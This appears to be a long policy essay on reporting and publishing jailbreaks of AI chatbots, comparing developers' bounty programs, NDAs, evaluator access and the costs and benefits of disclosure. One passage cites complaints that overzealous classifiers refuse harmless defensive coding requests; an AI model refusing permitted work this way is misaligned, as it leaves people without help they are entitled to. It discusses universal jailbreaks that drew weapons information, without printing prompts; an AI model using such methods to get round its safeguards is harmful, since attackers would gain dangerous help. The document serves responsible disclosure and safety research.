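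Finders have an interest in high scores, which bring larger bounties and more attention. While Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN announced that it already had 11 working jailbreaks for it. That count was a minimum, because the shutdown had cut 0DIN's testing short. It had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The fall suggests that Anthropic's safeguards had improved, but 11 trivial jailbreaks may matter less than one serious one. FAR.AI searched Fable 5 after its return and found no universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. This finding is compatible with 0DIN's count, because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

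A finder may also be a company with several interests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Axios wondered why Amazon would do such damage to its own investment. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government.

Governments can compare a jailbreak with classified knowledge of what attackers can do, but they can also have their own reasons for wanting a particular answer. Senator Mark Warner cited the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order. The officials who issued it had judged the severity themselves and gave Anthropic no specific details of their concern. Even an accurate judgment would have been hard to trust under those conditions.

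Critics have the same worry about scales that the industry writes for itself. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that Amazon's jailbreak was minor at most, but complained that Anthropic was trying to set rules for all its competitors. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, as some do. It would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's writer and Anthropic are both founding members of that project, so moving the scale there would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

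Independent scoring matters most for capability gain, because that score is decisive and the easiest to distort. Outsiders can check much of it by giving the same task to other public models and comparing the results, as Anthropic did to defend itself. A workable arrangement would let the finder and the developer each submit scores with reasons, and bring in a third party when the scores differ by more than one level. The third party would need to see the jailbreak, so both sides would have to trust them with it.

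Overrating a jailbreak also does harm. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, flags more harmless coding requests. In July, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", since software flaws remain when a model refuses to look for them.

A researcher working alone can't wait for an agreed grader, but can collect most of the evidence one would need: how many attempts worked, which other subjects the technique works on, and how long it took to find. Capability gain is harder to judge, because the researcher can only show that other chatbots don't give the same answer by asking them, which may break a rule such as OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing. For weapons, an amateur also can't tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one, and shouldn't try to find out. In that case the researcher should record the capability gain as "unknown" and handle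 the finding as if the score were high until somebody qualified has checked it.

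## Where to report and what each channel lets you publish

The people qualified to check a jailbreak usually work for the developer and can be hard to reach. The channel a researcher uses to report a jailbreak also affects what they may publish later. If one person jailbreaks Claude Fable 5 to get help with cyberattacks and another does so to get information about biological weapons, and each reports to the Anthropic program for that subject, the first can write about the jailbreak once they and Anthropic have agreed on a date, while the second may have to keep it secret forever.

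The table compares the main channels and gives the date of each set of rules. The rows on Anthropic's cyber program, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI follow Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who reviewed reporting channels in August 2026. They use the name SpaceXAI for the maker of Grok, formerly xAI, but the company's own terms use SpaceXSI. The Microsoft row describes its AI bounty as it opened in October 2023. Companies can change their rules, so researchers should check the live version before testing and save a copy. For its security bounty, Anthropic promises to apply the rules in force when each report arrived.

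| Channel | What it accepts | Who may submit | Payment | NDA | What you may publish, and when | May you tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model safety bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only that the program exists and that you take part, unless Anthropic consents | Not without consent |
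| Anthropic public form (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anyone | None offered | None stated | No rule stated | No rule stated |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program (August 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No | The finding, once you have coordinated the timing | Yes |
| Anthropic security bounty (May 2026) | Software flaws; jailbreaks are out of scope and go to an email address | HackerOne users | For software flaws only | None stated | Software flaws, after written confirmation | Yes |
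| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes | No prompts, outputs, findings or communications, under the wording of the previous round | No exception stated |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | AI abuse risks such as prompt injection; jailbreaks are out of scope | Anyone | For issues in scope | None stated | No rule stated for jailbreaks | No rule stated |
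| Google's in-product reports (August 2026) | Individual bad answers | Any user | None | No | No rule stated | No rule stated |
| Meta's disclosure program (August 2026) | Software flaws; jailbreaks are out of scope | No channel for jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | Not applicable | No rule stated for jailbreaks | No rule stated |
| SpaceXAI's safety email (August 2026) | Problems with its models, including jailbreaks | Anyone | None | None stated | No rule stated | No rule stated |
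| Microsoft AI bounty (October 2023) | Flaws that affect other users | Anyone | Up to $15,000, but not for jailbreaks in your own chat | No | Flaws in scope, after a fix | No rule stated for jailbreaks |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks of many companies' models | Outside researchers | Yes | Depends on its research terms | Depends on its disclosure policy | Depends on its research terms |

Where the table says "no rule stated", the developer's terms of use still apply (see section 2).

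### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes an ongoing search for universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers guarding against biological weapons. Accepted applicants sign an NDA, then get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the live classifiers, and a list of harmful biological questions. A new jailbreak must draw detailed, accurate answers to these questions. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion, and pays on a sliding scale.

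The NDA lets participants reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it. Everything else requires permission, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, the list of questions, details of the classifiers and the names of other participants. The ban also covers "any other information related to the Program", so a participant who found nothing couldn't say so without permission. Anthropic may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, with no time limit.

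The cyber jailbreak program, which Anthropic launched on HackerOne around the time it published its draft severity scale, has very different rules. Participants don't sign an NDA and may send the same jailbreak to other affected developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay them. The program is also too narrow to cover a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to explain nerve agents, or presumably a cyber jailbreak of an older Claude model.

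Anthropic's security bounty pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. The bounty's rules exclude jailbreaks but give a model bug bounty email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a user safety address for the same purpose. To be safe, someone who finds a jailbreak could send the report to both.

In the policy and the bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission. Neither document sets a deadline for that permission, though Anthropic aims to publish the details of flaws it finds in other companies' software after 30 or 45 days. The request may not apply to jailbreaks, since both documents put them out of scope. If it doesn't, researchers probably can't rely on Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three business days either.

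Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) also provides a form anyone can use to submit universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. Because of this form, Barton-Cooper and Gleave are slightly too pessimistic about biological jailbreaks of Claude when they argue that a person outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. However, Anthropic doesn't promise to reply, and the form doesn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons.

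Anthropic's documents conflict on whether someone who finds a jailbreak may warn other companies. In its Responsible Disclosure Policy, Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to every affected company and promises never to try to restrict such reports. Its model safety NDA forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the program without consent. A participant could cite the promise, but the NDA would probably prevail because it specifically covers jailbreaks, while the policy covers software flaws.

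A researcher whose jailbreak also works on ChatGPT can avoid this problem by telling OpenAI before signing anything with Anthropic. Anthropic pays bounties only for "novel" jailbreaks, so it might then refuse to pay. The researcher could ask about this when applying, without describing the jailbreak.

### OpenAI

On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants need a ChatGPT account and describe their experience and affiliation. If OpenAI accepts them, they sign an NDA. The program began with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI tells participants when the scope changes.

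OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the previous round, in which a participant had to find one prompt that, in a fresh chat, got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. Only the first person to do this would earn the full reward, $25,000 when the round opened. The NDA covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications, so the second person to succeed could miss the full reward and still be barred from publishing. A participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected their jailbreak couldn't publish their correspondence with OpenAI either.

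Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that OpenAI can pay a base bounty of $100,000 for an exceptional critical software flaw, twice what it pays for a universal biology jailbreak.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is for AI-specific problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws, such as an attacker's text hijacking a victim's AI agent. The program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and can be fixed in discrete steps. Getting the model to use rude language, or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine, doesn't qualify.

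OpenAI may reject a report of even a serious jailbreak if it doesn't work reliably. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that issues must be consistently reproducible, and that prompt injections must work in at least half of all attempts. A researcher who submits a less reliable jailbreak in the hope of an exception also reveals to OpenAI that they broke its ban on unsolicited safety testing.

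### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. They tried the route Google prefers, which is to report bad answers inside its products. A user can click a thumbs-down button and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgment and can't track the report. Google also has a form for legal complaints, where it asks why the answer is unlawful in the user's country and warns that it may take no action.

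Neither the button nor the form has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, so someone who uses them to report a universal jailbreak reports only one instance of it, not the underlying flaw.

SpaceXAI tells researchers to send problems with its models to a safety email address. Microsoft's 2023 bounty rules excluded attacks whose results only the attacker would see, and answers that were merely wrong or offensive. Google's exclusions that year were almost the same. Both companies treated an attack as a security problem if it harmed another user, but not if it only jailbroke the attacker's own chat, even if that chat contained weapon instructions.

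### Brokers and contests

0DIN buys jailbreaks of many companies' models and later publishes some of them. A typical entry in its *Public Disclosures* has a short description, a severity rating and a score, but no full prompt. Some entries describe how the request was disguised in enough detail that a skilled reader could build something similar, which puts them between levels 3 and 4 of the scale in section 1. Researchers who would object to that much detail may want to check before submitting whether they can prevent it.

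Contests are another option. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models. A contest can permit entrants to attack its chosen targets, but that permission wouldn't cover jailbreaks they had already found on their own accounts. Entrants should also check what the rules let them publish, since prize money can come with the same kind of NDA as a bounty.

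### Why developers kept jailbreaks out of bounties

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty, which opened in April 2023. It argued that model safety problems didn't fit the format because they weren't separate bugs that engineers could fix directly, and solving them often took substantial research. It asked people to report them through a feedback form instead. Google gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks.

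This was a reasonable position at the time. Developers relied mostly on training to make models refuse, and people with no special skills were constantly finding new jailbreaks. A company that paid for each one would have kept paying for variations on the same weakness. OpenAI still applies this reasoning to its Safety Bug Bounty. According to ITPro, the company wants to pay for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

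The spread of safety classifiers weakened the argument. Developers can retrain a classifier on a reported jailbreak without retraining the whole model, which is much closer to an ordinary repair. In 2024, Anthropic invited selected researchers to its first jailbreak bounty. It ran a second program with HackerOne to test classifiers before deploying them as part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are for models that might help someone make a weapon.

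These bounties also gave companies a way to count jailbreaks. A submission passes if its prompt gets answers to five fixed questions in a fresh chat. Such a test would be much harder to write for a chatbot that slowly encourages a user's delusions, and neither company's standing jailbreak bounty covers that kind of harm.

The cyber program for Fable 5 came last, within weeks of the government order that took the model offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe outside pressure explains why Anthropic is much more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones, and the timing supports them. But cybersecurity also has thousands of defenders who are used to published flaws and can act on them, while hardly anyone outside a developer can make good use of a prompt for making a pathogen. That difference may explain why the program has no NDA, even if pressure is probably the reason it exists.

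### Reports that nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI). His report contained screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

This is one report to one company, and xAI could have fixed the problem without telling him. The silence was still a problem, because coordinated disclosure depends on both sides agreeing when to publish. A finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the developer is working on a fix or never read the email.

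Well-connected researchers have trouble getting developers to act on their findings too. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to the organization but dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. The two have also had to contact people they knew at developers to get a finding noticed, which most hobbyists can't do.

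Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because victims could later use the documents to prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism.

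This shows that developers care about liability, but not that they ignore emails because of it. Ignoring them would be a poor legal strategy, because the sender keeps a copy and a jury would probably be harder on a company that ignored a warning than on one that replied and tried to fix the problem. It seems at least as likely that the inbox is understaffed.

### For and against NDAs

NDAs are easiest to defend for jailbreaks that produce instructions for biological weapons. If someone posts a working prompt before the developer blocks it, anyone can use it to get those instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize current NDAs, acknowledge this danger and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks.

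Bounty participants also learn non-public information that would help someone plan an attack, such as which questions worry the developer most and how its classifiers work. In return for secrecy, the developer lets them do testing that would otherwise break the terms of use.

Some details of a jailbreak should stay private even after the vendor fixes it. A classifier that blocks the reported prompt may miss a close variant, so publishing the prompt can still help an attacker find one that works. The case for withholding harmful outputs is even clearer, because the fix doesn't make them any safer.

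None of this justifies permanently concealing that a safeguard failed. A statement such as "A tester found a universal jailbreak in March, and the developer blocked it nine days later" gives attackers almost no help, but users and regulators can learn something from it about how reliable the safeguard is and how fast the company reacts. Under the current NDAs, a participant would need permission to publish that statement, while the developer would not. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so the public is likely to hear more about failed jailbreak attempts than successful ones.

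An NDA without an end date also removes the pressure to fix anything. A software vendor knows that the researcher will publish when the embargo ends, but a developer whose testers can never publish has no such deadline. The testers may also be unable to warn governments or other developers, because neither company's published rules make an exception for them. US law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to an official in order to report a suspected violation of the law, but a jailbreak's existence usually isn't a violation.

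NDAs may also deter the people developers most want to recruit. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that the NDA would silence participants and leave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One user with relevant interests wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

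A few forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers choose to post their findings on X. If NDAs are part of the reason, they lead to the publication of some dangerous prompts, which they are supposed to prevent. Anthropic itself has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone malicious who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market.

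An NDA won't stop a determined attacker, who has little reason to apply under their own name and wouldn't worry much about a lawsuit. It mostly binds well-meaning people, but it is still useful because it requires them to ask before posting, and they can misjudge what is safe.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. They would let participants inform governments and other affected developers, and publish high-level descriptions after a fix or a reasonable period (see section 1). On the six-level scale, their proposal would keep levels 5 and 6 secret, allow publication of levels 1 to 3, and leave level 4 open to debate. This seems about right for biological jailbreaks. The "reasonable period" should be a fixed number of days, because otherwise the developer would decide what is reasonable.

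### What remains for someone who refuses to sign

A person who won't sign an NDA gives up the two biggest bounties but still has several ways to report:

- **A cyber jailbreak of Fable 5:** Anthropic's cyber program, which has the clearest permission to publish.
- **A universal biology jailbreak of Claude:** Anthropic's public form.
- **Any other jailbreak of Claude:** Anthropic's two email addresses.
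- **A jailbreak of ChatGPT:** the Safety Bug Bounty, with a request for an exception.
- **A jailbreak of Grok:** SpaceXAI's safety address.
- **A jailbreak of Gemini:** the buttons inside the product, or an employee whom the researcher knows.
- **A jailbreak of several companies' models:** a separate report to each, or an attempt to interest a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

Most of these routes come with no promise of payment, a reply or protection from a ban. Before sharing the jailbreak prompt, researchers worried about their accounts could ask the developer whether it will accept the report and promise not to act against them.

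Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate a jailbreak, which normally means the prompt, model version, date and success rate. A report rarely needs a full set of weapon instructions, and Barton-Cooper redacted his evidence even when writing to the developer. Anthropic's policy for software flaws also asks finders to mention any plans to publish. This is sensible for jailbreaks too, because a developer that knows the publication date can object beforehand.

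The report should never make silence conditional on payment. Anthropic's rules deny safe harbor to anyone who does this, and a prosecutor might call it extortion. Writing "I plan to publish a general description on March 1" gives notice, but adding "unless you pay me" makes it a threat.

A researcher who refuses to sign an NDA remains free to publish, subject to the law and the terms of use, but may still agree to confidentiality later by accident. Bounty platforms and brokers have their own terms, and a researcher who clicks through them to upload a report may accept a duty of confidentiality even without a separate NDA.

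### What contracted evaluators may publish

Some outsiders test models under contract with the developer, and a few of them now have far stronger publication rights than bounty participants. They mostly test whether models misbehave on their own, and only some of their work involves jailbreaks. But their contracts show how much openness developers will accept from people with access to confidential information.

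Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

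Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and have the weakest publication rights, since they need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so its subject is the closest to that of the model safety bounty.

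A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

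A stricter rule applies to Apollo's conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

| Who is publishing | Do they need approval? | What can the developer keep out? | Can they object publicly? |
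|---|---|---|---|
| Participant in Anthropic's model safety bounty | Yes | Everything except the program's existence and their own participation | Not without consent |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Yes | Whatever Anthropic doesn't approve | No such right announced |
| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | No | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Only for what employees tell them, unless they can establish it independently | Confidential information | Yes, by explaining how redactions affect their conclusions |

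The other OpenAI assessors work under different limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that will provide "independent insights to the company and to the public". But according to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors included giving the company time to deal with problems before the public reads about them.

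Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

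Restricting access can limit a report as much as restricting publication. An assessor can't report employees' messages about a failed safeguard without seeing them, even if OpenAI redacts nothing. METR's promise to describe the limits of its access to Anthropic is therefore almost as useful as its right to criticize redactions.

These rights are new and came out of hard bargaining. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

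METR can publish without approval, even though its staff can learn far more about Anthropic's weaknesses than a bounty participant with a list of questions and a test account. This makes the current bounty NDAs harder to justify. Anthropic could reply that METR is an established organization with a reputation to lose, and that negotiating redactions with six people is easier than with everyone who joins a bounty.

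That is a fair reason to review participants' drafts more strictly than METR's. But Anthropic could still define in advance what participants must leave out, let them publish the rest, and let them say that they removed something at its request.

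## Whether publishing does more good than harm

Even when a researcher is allowed to publish a jailbreak, either publishing it or staying silent may do harm. People on both sides mostly want less misuse. They disagree about how many attackers would learn something they couldn't have worked out themselves, and how many weaknesses developers would fix only because somebody made them public.

### Door locks, software and text generators

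In 2003 a computer security researcher, Matt Blaze, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing flaws was normal among software researchers.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) trace the clash to differences in how easily flaws can be repaired. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet, but somebody has to replace door locks one building at a time. They cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that open source programmers learn about their mistakes when outsiders read the code, while an army that publishes a map of its minefields learns very little. Shapiro and Siegel studied when governments should publish information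 that terrorists could use. They thought it depended on whether the terrorists probably had the information already and whether openness would help the government find and fix weaknesses.

AI researchers had the same argument in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics replied with arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own copy to show that a partial release was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics were relying on conclusions from software security, where flaws are unusually easy to fix. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, though they left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

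Shevlane and Dafoe's examples were mostly of AI that exploits people's habits. In one, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch the human tendency to trust a familiar voice. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in a product, which the product's owner can change. By their criteria, a jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is closer to a software flaw than to a faked voice, if the developer can block it. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like the master key, because the repair has to reach copies that the developer doesn't control.

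### Information hazards

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his categories fit jailbreak reports well:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The exact prompt and the harmful output (levels 5 and 6 in section 1) are data hazards.
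- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. The method of a jailbreak is one, and so, for a skilled reader, is its general class.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already known.

Attention hazards weaken the common excuse that a prompt was already on the internet. Attackers can find thousands of old prompts, but many no longer work. A researcher who announces that a particular one still works on a new model saves attackers the work of finding it.

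Bostrom also has a category called "spoiler hazard", which covers Gaslamp's murderer.

He is also wary of secrecy. Clumsy attempts to suppress information often advertise it. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* in the 1980s helped make a rather dull book a bestseller. Secrecy has often served special interests, and he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. He doesn't try to estimate how often the harms outweigh the benefits, so his categories help a researcher notice risks but can't settle whether to publish.

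### The case for publishing

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Developers fix jailbreaks that become public.
2. Users and governments need to know how well safeguards work.
3. Other researchers must be able to check the finding.
4. Attackers will find the jailbreak anyway, so publishing it costs little.

Some attackers appear to believe that developers fix jailbreaks that become public. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, found users of the chat platform Discord asking others to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests (see section 4), expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they wrote new versions that used the same underlying mechanisms. Against some models, many of them worked. Publishing a prompt can therefore lead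 developers to block one wording while teaching everybody the method. An agreed deadline also puts pressure on a developer before attackers know about the jailbreak, but it only works if researchers sometimes publish when a developer misses it.

The public's need to know is easy to defend. For example, a school choosing a chatbot should be able to find out which ones can be jailbroken with little effort. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is many insiders' main source of power, so it's no surprise that they consider publication dangerous. A developer may be right that a jailbreak is too dangerous to publish, but it might make the same claim about one that was only embarrassing.

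However, the school doesn't need the prompt. It can compare chatbots by how often their safeguards fail (level 2). Most of the people at risk also can't protect themselves by reading the method. A company can switch off server software with a known flaw, but the victim of a jailbreak may be someone who has never used the chatbot. Writing about text generators, Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argued that letting users "decide for themselves" doesn't empower them if they have no good options. The need to know is therefore a good reason to publish that a safeguard failed, but a poor reason to publish instructions.

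Checking a finding usually takes more detail, because screenshots can be faked and a model can give a confident answer that is wrong. Public prompts also help people who build defenses. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak detector developed partly from prompts that people had posted and voted on at a public website.

The objection is that a result can be checked without showing it to everyone. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, omits its successful prompts but lets researchers request them. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report to governments, developers and established security researchers. This mostly answers the worry about checking, but the original researchers still decide who gets access, and they may be slow to reply to a hobbyist or a rival who hopes to prove them wrong.

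The last premise is that attackers would get the knowledge even if nobody published it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". They warn against thinking only of the most capable attackers. Less skilled attackers need a researcher's help even if an intelligence service may not. Publication gives the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A ready-made prompt extends that range to people with very little skill, since almost anyone can paste text into a chatbot.

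Researchers sometimes add that if they don't publish, a colleague soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right, because if ten people find the same jailbreak and all publish it because they expect someone else to, it will become public even if they would all have preferred to keep it private.

### The case against publishing

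Opponents argue that publication helps attackers who couldn't have found the jailbreak on their own, that fixes are slow or partial, and that the method will work on other companies' models.

A published jailbreak can give an unskilled person both access to a model's expert help and some of the skill they lack. This weakens the old argument that unskilled attackers can't do much with what they read, which assumed that someone who can't find a jailbreak probably can't grow a virus either. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet, though carrying out such a plan is much harder than writing it.

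A better reply is that many models already have plenty of working jailbreaks, so publishing one more hardly helps an attacker. The worry is therefore serious for well-defended models and much less so for the others.

Slow fixes make publication more dangerous because attackers have longer to use what they read. But secrecy can itself cause the delay, since a developer whose testers can never publish is under less pressure to fix flaws quickly (see section 5). Keeping a flaw secret doesn't prevent attacks either. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's effects on software vulnerability research, cites an earlier finding that attacks using undisclosed software flaws lasted 312 days on average before the flaws were disclosed.

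The risk to other companies' models can also be an argument for publishing. If a jailbreak of ChatGPT also works on a small company's chatbot, the small company needs to know, but it may have no contact with the researcher. Publication would reach every affected developer at once. It would also reach attackers, who could use the prompt within minutes, while a developer would need days or weeks to respond. Private warnings are clearly better when the affected companies are few and easy to identify. The case for publication is stronger when hundreds of products are built on other people's models, because private warnings will miss many of them.

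### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to write phishing emails, and the company plans to retire the model in 12 months. All the numbers below are invented.

A few criminals already know the jailbreak and misuse it twice a month. If a researcher publishes the exact prompt, misuse rises to 30 cases a month, but the bad publicity gets the developer to fix the problem in half a month. Alternatively, the researcher can report it privately and agree to a three-month embargo.

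| What the researcher does | Misuses if a fix is possible | Misuses if no fix is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 2 × 12 = 24 | 2 × 12 = 24 |
| Publishes at once | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 30 × 12 = 360 |
| Reports privately, and the fix arrives when the embargo ends | 2 × 3 = 6 | Cannot happen |
| Reports privately, then publishes because the developer missed the deadline | 6 + 15 = 21 | 6 + (30 × 9) = 276 |

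When a fix is possible, the embargo gives the best result if the developer meets the deadline, but publishing at once is better if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the developer meets the deadline, the expected number of misuses under an embargo is 6*p* + 21(1 − *p*), or 21 − 15*p*. The researcher should choose the embargo if *p* is more than 40%, because the expected number is then below the 15 from publishing at once.

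If no fix is possible, the answer reverses, because immediate publication leads to 360 misuses and silence to 24. The researcher may not know beforehand whether a fix is possible. If *q* is the chance that it isn't, immediate publication leads to 15 + 345*q* misuses on average, which is fewer than 24 only if *q* is below about 2.6%. On these numbers, someone who chooses immediate publication over silence should be almost certain that the developer can fix the jailbreak. The fix also has to come quickly, because at 30 misuses a month, publication leads to as many misuses in about 24 days as silence does in a year.

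The researcher may also learn during the embargo that no fix is coming. Publishing on the agreed date would then be a mistake, at least if the exact prompt is included. According to Bostrom, the physicist Richard Feynman thought he had been right to join the atomic bomb project, because Hitler might get the bomb first, but that he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without it. A researcher who chose a publication date to hurry a repair has the same reason to reconsider once no repair is expected. But if a developer knows that researchers stay silent about unfixable jailbreaks, it has a reason to call every jailbreak unfixable.

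The table is based on quiet misuse staying at two cases a month. If word spread among criminals and the monthly number doubled every three months, staying silent would result in 90 misuses, not 24. Publishing a prompt that had no fix would still be worse than staying silent.

### What the count leaves out

The example treats all misuses as equal. That may be acceptable for phishing emails, but one more biological attack could do more harm than thousands of those emails. For the most dangerous subjects, a researcher can't rely on an average, because a small chance of a single attack may account for most of the expected harm.

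Weighing the good against the harm leaves out who is responsible. A criminal who uses a published prompt is more to blame than the researcher who posted it, but the researcher shares the blame if the misuse was easy to foresee. Some people would say that the criminal's choice clears the researcher entirely, even then. People cheated by phishing emails written with the prompt never agreed to bear the risk of a publication that benefits others. But if the researcher keeps quiet about a faulty safeguard, people go on relying on it without having agreed to that risk either.

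Honesty may have a value that a tally of benefits and harms doesn't include. Bostrom thinks the best reason for a firm commitment to open inquiry may be that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and each convenient exception weakens them. A researcher who lets a developer describe a broken safeguard as sound helps weaken them. This is a reason not to mislead people about the finding, but a report can be truthful without including the prompt.

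### Do people reuse published attacks?

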